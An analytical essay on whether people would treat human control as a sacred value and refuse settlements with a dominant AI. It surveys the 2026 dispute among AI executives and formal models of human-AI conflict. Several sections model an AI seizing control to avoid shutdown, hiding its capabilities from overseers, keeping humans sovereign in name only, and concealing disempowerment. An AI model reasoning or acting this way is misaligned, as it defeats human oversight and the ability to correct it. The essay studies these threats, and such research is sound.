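Most people seem to think first of the victims. This would make them more likely to accept a settlement, since the deaths in a war with AI would matter more to them than the abstract question of who shapes the next million years. They would also be less likely to object to a peaceful arrangement under which humans gradually had fewer children and died out. But people's answers changed a great deal depending on the description they were given, and anyone campaigning against a settlement could emphasise the glorious future that humans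 would be giving up.

Some people would not regret the loss. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who pioneered training AI by trial and reward, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, since humans succeeded earlier species. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes Sutton alongside Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. In an argument with Elon Musk, Page said he expected different kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best one won, and he called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans.

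Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, and they call wiping out humanity a grotesque tragedy. But they want humanity to build superintelligence one day, after learning how to do it well. They don't hold that humans must rule forever, and they think a future locked into the values of 21st-century humans would be dystopian. They oppose handing the future to the first superintelligence that companies manage to produce, because they expect it would create nothing of value, for humans or for anyone else.

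Their objection would therefore weaken if they became convinced that a particular AI would create a rich and varied future. A person who held human control sacred would still object. Surveys that count both as opponents of superintelligence don't distinguish between these views.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to superintelligent AI. The argument began with Mills's report on Anthropic employees who favour a handover in many cases. The reasoning she describes starts with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. Likewise, if AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

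Mills collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that seemed to lean this way. In February, Amodei told the New York Times that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in humans. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

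Rivals took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and, according to Castro, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, told Mills that people who work on AI safety very commonly expected a handover, though not all of them welcomed it. Musk repeated his old view that humans would become something like pet Labradors.

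Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will, and said that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thought it might be necessary to limit how far AI builds its own successors without supervision. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

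He then accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

Amodei, Altman and Wang all officially reject AI government, but their statements are weak evidence of what they would do if rejecting it meant giving something up. All three compete for the same customers, and Anthropic had gone public the week before. Mills reports that some executives privately worried that talk of handing decisions to AI was feeding a public backlash against it. They have an incentive to sound as if human control were sacred, whatever they believe.

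The distinction between governing and doing tasks would also be hard to maintain, because people could be quietly sidelined one task at a time. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening. Parliament could still meet in such a world without anyone having crossed the line that Amodei drew.

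### The experiment that nobody has run

Researchers appear not to have tested whether material offers backfire when people are asked to give up human control to AI. Neither the bargaining games nor the polls offered people anything in exchange for control. The research on moral opposition asked whether benefits would change people's minds, but only in general terms and about things like art and legal advice. Friis and Riley came closest, with a second scenario that promised better and cheaper service. Support for AI in the most sacrosanct jobs did not change, whereas absolutists in the West Bank and Gaza grew angrier when researchers added money to a proposed deal. The comparison is limited, though, because Friis and Riley described a cheaper service and did not ask people to surrender anything to an enemy.

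Most work on AI and sacred values has looked at AI as a go-between rather than a ruler. Chen (2025), in *Preserving Human Autonomy in AI-Mediated Negotiations*, studied language models in simulated negotiations and found that they traded ordinary interests well but handled beliefs and values poorly, tending to oversimplify them. An AI power with the same weakness might offer money to people who would be offended by it, but Chen did not test offers that asked people to give up control.

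The missing study could copy Ginges and Atran's design. Researchers would first identify the absolutists by asking whether people could ever accept AI systems having the final say over Earth. Everyone would then read one of four randomly assigned versions of a settlement. The first would be the bare deal, the second would add great wealth and cures for most diseases, the third would add formal recognition of human dignity and ownership of the planet, and the fourth would state that humans had a 1% chance of winning a war. Participants would report their anger, whether they would vote for the deal, and whether they would support violence against it. If 30% of people were absolutists, as the share saying "never" to superhuman AI suggests, 4,000 participants would put about 300 absolutists in each group.

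The fourth version matters most because its hopeless odds would separate people who value control very highly from people who value resisting. If offering money increases opposition in the second version, that would weaken the case that abundance can buy peace, though it would show only that money angers people who would refuse anyway.

Participants would still be imagining an AI power that does not exist, and some would picture a chatbot while others pictured an AI from a film. Researchers could partly fix this by showing everyone the same detailed account of the AI's record, and varying whether it had kept its promises or killed anyone. They could also offer some participants money to sign a statement accepting AI rule, as Berns and colleagues did with other beliefs, so that those who refused would at least have to give up the money. They would have to repeat the survey every year or two,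 since attitudes to AI are changing quickly and a threatened population may come to hold sacred what it used to take for granted.

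## From refusal to violence: models and scenarios of human-AI conflict

Without such a survey, predictions of how humans would respond to a dominant AI come mostly from formal models. These models usually assume that humans refuse when they misjudge their odds of winning or mistrust the AI. Hardly any include people who judge the odds correctly, believe its promises and still refuse.

### Rational humans and an AI of similar strength

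In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI & Society*, published online July 2025), Simon Goldstein considers AI systems that want different things from humans, plan strategically and have roughly as much power as humanity. He leaves out much stronger AI because it would lose almost nothing in a conflict and so have little reason to bargain, like a person stepping on an anthill. He also assumes that both sides mostly act rationally, and calls this a worst case because war could then come even if nobody made a mistake.

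Like Dai, Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win and humans to distrust an opponent that grows stronger every year. He adds that some people may never take AI seriously as an opponent. They would put their chance of victory at 100% and see nothing to negotiate.

Goldstein also gives a reason why a war, once begun, might not stay limited. Human armies often stop at a coastline or a border, and they spare civilians partly because they want their own civilians spared. The economist Thomas Schelling called such natural stopping places focal points. AI systems may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both hold back, each gets 0.4. If both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these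 payoffs, holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same, and without focal points neither side has much reason to expect that. A refusal that began with the sabotage of a few data centres could grow into a much worse conflict.

Two of Goldstein's examples come close to indivisible issues, though he does not list indivisibility among his causes of war. Humans may want an off-switch on powerful AI systems and a veto over how far those systems improve themselves, and the AI systems may resist both. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because every partial concession also changes who would win a later war. He counts this as a commitment problem, so a trustworthy guarantee would in principle solve it. But someone who holds human control sacred would refuse to give up the off-switch even with that guarantee.

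Goldstein's proposals for peace raise the same difficulty. He suggests giving AI systems citizenship in existing countries, or a state of their own somewhere like Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect. These ideas make sense if sovereignty can be divided like other goods. But a person who believes that Earth belongs to humans might see a machine state in Antarctica as a reason to fight, though Antarctica would be easier to give up than most places because it is nobody's homeland.

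Arguments about a race between states to build superintelligence tend to treat sovereignty in the same way, following Fearon in setting indivisibility aside. On this view, a country might attack a rival that was about to build superintelligence, but only because nothing would hold the rival to its promises afterwards. If a share of the new wealth were guaranteed, accepting it would be better than risking a nuclear war. That may be true for many governments, but it assumes that national independence can be traded for other goods, and many Ukrainians in the wartime surveys refused to trade theirs.

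The bargaining model also assumes that AI systems would rather settle than fight if fighting is wasteful. In *Age of LLM* (2026), language models played a war game in pairs and could negotiate as they fought, but they rarely settled. They accepted 3 of 46 ceasefires, 3 of 59 ultimatums and 1 of 14 peace proposals. However, a win earned three points and an agreed peace earned each side one, so the winner of a war gained more than both sides together did from peace. Fearon assumes instead that war destroys value, so the game is weak evidence about AI powers that would lose something by fighting.

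### Trusting the AI or striking first

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would overthrow the humans who can switch it off. In the model, the AI earns a steady reward in every period it runs, and humans shut it down with a fixed probability per period. The AI can instead take over, which always succeeds and permanently ends the risk of shutdown but brings a one-time loss. Suppose the AI is patient, valuing each period at 99% of the one before, and the chance of shutdown is 1% per period. Staying peaceful is then worth about 50 periods of reward and taking over is worth 99 minus the loss, so the AI will take over if the loss is less than about 49 periods of reward.

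Humans who know this can either trust the AI or try to shut it down first. Saklakov concludes that peace can be stable only if the AI would lose by taking over, whether because it cares about humans or because a takeover would be ruinous.

Neither side can offer the other anything in this model, but its formulas show what a deal would do. If humans permanently gave up the off-switch, the chance of shutdown would be zero and staying peaceful would be worth 100 periods of reward to the AI. It would then have no reason to take over, even if a takeover required no sacrifice of reward. If humans instead became more determined to keep control, and the chance of shutdown rose to 10%, the AI would give up as much as 90 periods of reward to remove that risk.

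So for peace with an uncaring AI, humans would have to give up the off-switch, which is roughly what they would give up in a subordinate settlement. People who hold control sacred would refuse, and by keeping the ability to shut the AI down, they would increase what it gains from attacking. War could then begin without any human attacking first. The model probably exaggerates this danger, because Saklakov assumes a takeover cannot fail, and the AI would be less tempted by one that might.

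### Disagreement without war

Mohseni treats disagreement more broadly, as whatever happens if the two sides stop cooperating. That could mean war, or it could mean that AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and materials without any fighting. If the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what humans have, humans would lose nothing by refusing.

In this model, humans can press for good terms if the AI needs what they supply or if they can damage it, and the two kinds of leverage add together. An AI that could produce 90% as much without humans, and would lose another 5% of its potential output in a conflict, would give up as much as 15% of resources to avoid a breakdown. Once it became self-sufficient, it would give up at most 5%.

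In one extension, Mohseni supposes that humans value control, meaning the ability to correct the AI, so highly that no gain in consumption could make up for losing all of it. This is closer to a sacred value than anything in Goldstein's or Saklakov's work, but humans might still give up control if the threat were bad enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that life before AI was worth 0.8 to humans, 0.6 from control and 0.2 from consumption. A settlement with unlimited wealth and no control would be worth at most 0.4. Humans would refuse it if a breakdown would leave them with more than half of the original 0.8. If a breakdown would leave them with less than half, they would accept a generous enough settlement.

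### Five paths

A dominant AI power and humanity could get from here to violence, or avoid it, in several ways, which differ most in what people would see happening.

| What happens | What people would notice | Would it offend a sacred value? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans refuse an open offer and fight | The terms, the threat and the fighting | Yes, because the offer names the trade |
| Humans refuse an open offer and nobody fights | The terms, then perhaps rising prices for land and energy | Yes, but the value may demand no more than refusal |
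| Leaders accept and the public resists | A treaty, and the people who signed it | Yes, and the anger would fall first on the leaders |
| AI powers let humans keep the title | Familiar institutions, perhaps an apology | For some people, depending on whether they believe the gesture |
| AI powers never make an offer | Better services and fewer decisions left to people | Rarely, until somebody adds up the changes |

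### Fighting over an open offer

An open offer could lead to a real war only if humans could fight back, so this path fits best in the period Goldstein models, before AI systems become overwhelmingly strong. Mistrust and misjudged odds would be at their worst in the same period, which makes it hard to say how much sacred values would add. In Finland in 1939, these two factors explained most of the refusal. The anger that offers of money provoked in the West Bank and Gaza might make a war more bitter, but the experiments don't show that it would start one.

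Humans would also have to act together. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit goals, so nobody could accept or refuse on its behalf. Some governments would probably accept the terms while others fought. Goldstein notes that data centres may be in human cities. A country that attacked the AI's hardware could therefore kill citizens of a country that had made peace with the AI, which would make the war partly one between humans.

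### Refusing without fighting

The Lakota have refused the money for the Black Hills for decades without going to war over it. Humans could likewise refuse an AI power's terms without going to war as long as they weren't physically in the way of something it needed, since it could do without their formal agreement. An AI that wanted the land under a city would have to buy people out or remove them, and any violence would probably begin with the removal, as resistance did among the Gaza settlers in 2005.

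Humans could refuse more effectively by acting earlier, while they still control the supply of chips and electricity and can halt the development of more capable AI. In Mohseni's model, they halt it when they expect worse terms later. A halt wastes gains that both sides could have shared, and a credible promise would make it unnecessary.

However, the threat of a halt can also lead AI systems to hide their abilities. Mohseni finds that every highly capable AI will do this, including one that cares about humans, if humans would stop any such AI they discovered, such systems are fairly rare, and an AI loses less by hiding its abilities than it expects to gain by continuing. A firm public policy of refusal could therefore give AI systems a reason never to make an open offer.

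### When leaders accept and the public does not

Some humans would have more reason than others to sign a peace deal with AI. In Mohseni's model, bargaining power belongs to whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. Even if the AI cares about nobody, a small group in that position can stay better off than before AI until the AI is nearly self-sufficient. Everyone else falls behind much sooner. This group could find a deal sensible that the public sees as treason, and Tetlock's experiments suggest that people would be furious with anyone who seemed to have weighed the trade-off.

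Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks conflict between humans is plausible even without a treaty. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and companies depend on AI, facing a resistance movement of people who have lost work or independence to it. His precedents are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which crowds destroyed threshing machines.

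Those riots show that technology can provoke organised violence. But the rioters were mainly defending their livelihoods, an ordinary interest that money could have met, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived. The present-day resistance to AI that he describes includes hunger strikes, union bargaining and attempts to corrupt training data. There is little evidence for a civil war over AI, though a treaty that surrendered human control would be a much greater provocation than threshing machines were.

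### Letting humans keep the title

A clever AI power might redesign the offer so that humans remained sovereign in name. Mohseni's extension on control shows why the AI could give up little by doing this. In it, humans value having control however seldom it changes what the AI does, while the AI minds only the corrections that happen. Suppose humans value control as much as consumption. If full control meant that humans would certainly correct the AI, the AI might have to give their welfare a weight of two-thirds in its own goals before it accepted. If full control led to a correction only one time in twenty, a weight of about 9% would be enough. An AI that cared little about humans might therefore leave them a parliament, courts and even an off-switch, provided they rarely used these to change what it did.

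Some real cases favour this path. Symbolic concessions calmed absolutists in the surveys of Israelis and Palestinians, and Japan surrendered in 1945 with its emperor still on the throne. But the humans in Mohseni's model are easier to satisfy than real people, because they care how much control they hold, not whether it works. Real people would test it, and the first time a parliament voted to stop something and the AI went ahead anyway, the title would start to look like an insult. Some people might then become more willing to resist than if nobody had pretended that humans were in control.

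### When nobody makes an offer

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could be quietly sidelined in the economy, culture and the state. People would have less influence through voting and consumer choice, though elections and parliaments could continue.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes in more detail a sequence in which nobody has to wish humans harm. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI. People lose practice at making those decisions and eventually can no longer challenge the results.

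A person who would never sell control has nothing to refuse here, and Friis and Riley's survey of occupations suggests that principles would stop the process only at a late stage. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture shapes what people want, so if AI systems came to shape culture, people's wishes could change too, and they might never feel the loss that would make them resist.

Jedlička wrote partly in reply to Kulveit and colleagues and thinks they portray humans as far too passive. In his reading, they barely consider open conflict and assume that AI-enhanced security forces would contain any revolution. He appeals to reactance, people's well-studied tendency to want a freedom back when they feel someone is taking it away. He also expects people to react before the technology arrives. If enough of them believe that superintelligence is coming, protests and laws could slow or stop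 it, making the prediction self-defeating.

The disagreement is about whether people would recognise what they were losing. Reactance occurs only if they feel a threat. The American polls on superhuman AI suggest that many people already do, but respondents were reading a description of the whole outcome. In daily life they would encounter it gradually, as a series of conveniences.

### Submit or die out

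Suppose instead that an AI power openly demanded control and threatened to exterminate humanity if it refused. This would be a tragic trade-off.

People would survive submission but not refusal, and they would lose control of the future either way. Surrender might also be reversible. By the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. Over several centuries, the AI's goals might change or a rival AI might take the humans' side. Refusal also differs from a soldier's choice to die for freedom, because a government that refused would be choosing death for children and for the many adults who would rather live under AI rule.

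The case for refusing begins with doubts about whether submission would protect humans. An AI that can exterminate humans before the deal could probably do so more effectively afterwards. The threat could also be empty. An AI that asks for consent presumably wants something from living people, which is a reason to doubt that it would kill them all.

Suppose someone thinks the AI is 80% likely to keep its promise and considers life under its rule half as good as life in freedom. Submission is then worth 40% as much as a free life on average. If refusing means either freedom or death, refusal is better only if the threat is more than 40% likely to be a bluff. A person who sees no value in survival without self-rule would refuse at any odds, while someone who cares only about survival would refuse only if they thought a bluff was more than 80% likely.

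Going by Schubert, Caviola and Faber's results, most people would probably lean towards submission. But violence could follow even if only a minority refused. If 90% submitted and 10% fought, the AI power would have to decide whether to punish everyone for the minority's refusal.

### Do sacred values make violence likelier?

The best argument that sacred values raise the risk of war doesn't require most people to hold them. A settlement lasts only if nearly everyone puts up with it, and a few thousand people are enough to start a fight. If a large minority thinks human control can't be traded for wealth, offers of wealth will enrage the people most likely to use force, and leaders who favour a deal will fear for their careers or their lives. The AI power then can't be sure whether the next government will honour the agreement or try to shut it down. In Saklakov's model, a higher chance of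 shutdown is enough to make striking first worthwhile. Sacred values could therefore cause a war even if the AI preferred peace and most humans would have accepted its terms, because the AI could not trust humans to keep the agreement.

A sufficiently capable AI might foresee all this and avoid provoking anyone. Jedlička grants in a footnote that an advanced system with enough data might be able to predict social upheavals and even steer them. It could move slowly, never use the word "submission" and offer recognition before money. But it would also see harsher options. If some people will never consent, its safest course may be to disarm everyone quietly before asking for anything. There may also be many AI systems, and Saklakov conjectures that a single one with something to gain from a takeover could pull the others into conflict, however tactful they were.

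Hopeless resistance might also stay small. Ukrainians have been more willing to give up land when the war looked worse, and most people in occupied Europe kept working. But the size of a revolt is hard to predict. Jedlička cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds, in which each person joins a riot once enough others have. In this model, two almost identical populations can behave very differently. If one person in a group of 100 will riot alone, another will join one rioter, another will join two, and so on, all 100 end up rioting. If the second person waits for two rioters instead of one, only the first person riots.

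Refusal might even win humans better terms by deterring AI powers from pushing too hard. With the invented numbers used earlier for the bargaining model, humans who faced 99% odds of defeat would accept any share if they placed no value on resisting, and would fight if they valued it at 0.5. If they valued it at 0.3, they would hold out for 16% of the resources, and the AI would rather concede that than fight. But valuing resistance too highly could prevent a settlement, and neither side would know exactly how much was too much.

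Mohseni recommends that humans preserve their ability to impose costs on AI. But he assumes that this ability matters less as AI grows more capable, so humans would need to secure binding promises before an AI power could dictate terms.

The hope that an AI would avoid outrage has another weakness, because the easiest way to avoid outrage is to hide what is happening. If people learned that their parliament had decided nothing important for ten years, they would discover both the loss and the deceit, and would have no reason to believe further promises. They would also see all at once the changes they had accepted little by little. Jedlička thinks that change could proceed gradually for a long time and then end in a revolt that seemed to come without warning.

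If people discovered late that they had lost control, they might only despair or riot for a few days, because they would have little left to fight with. It would be more dangerous for them to find out earlier, at a point when they had lost enough control to be outraged but still held enough power stations, chip factories and weapons to believe they could win it back.
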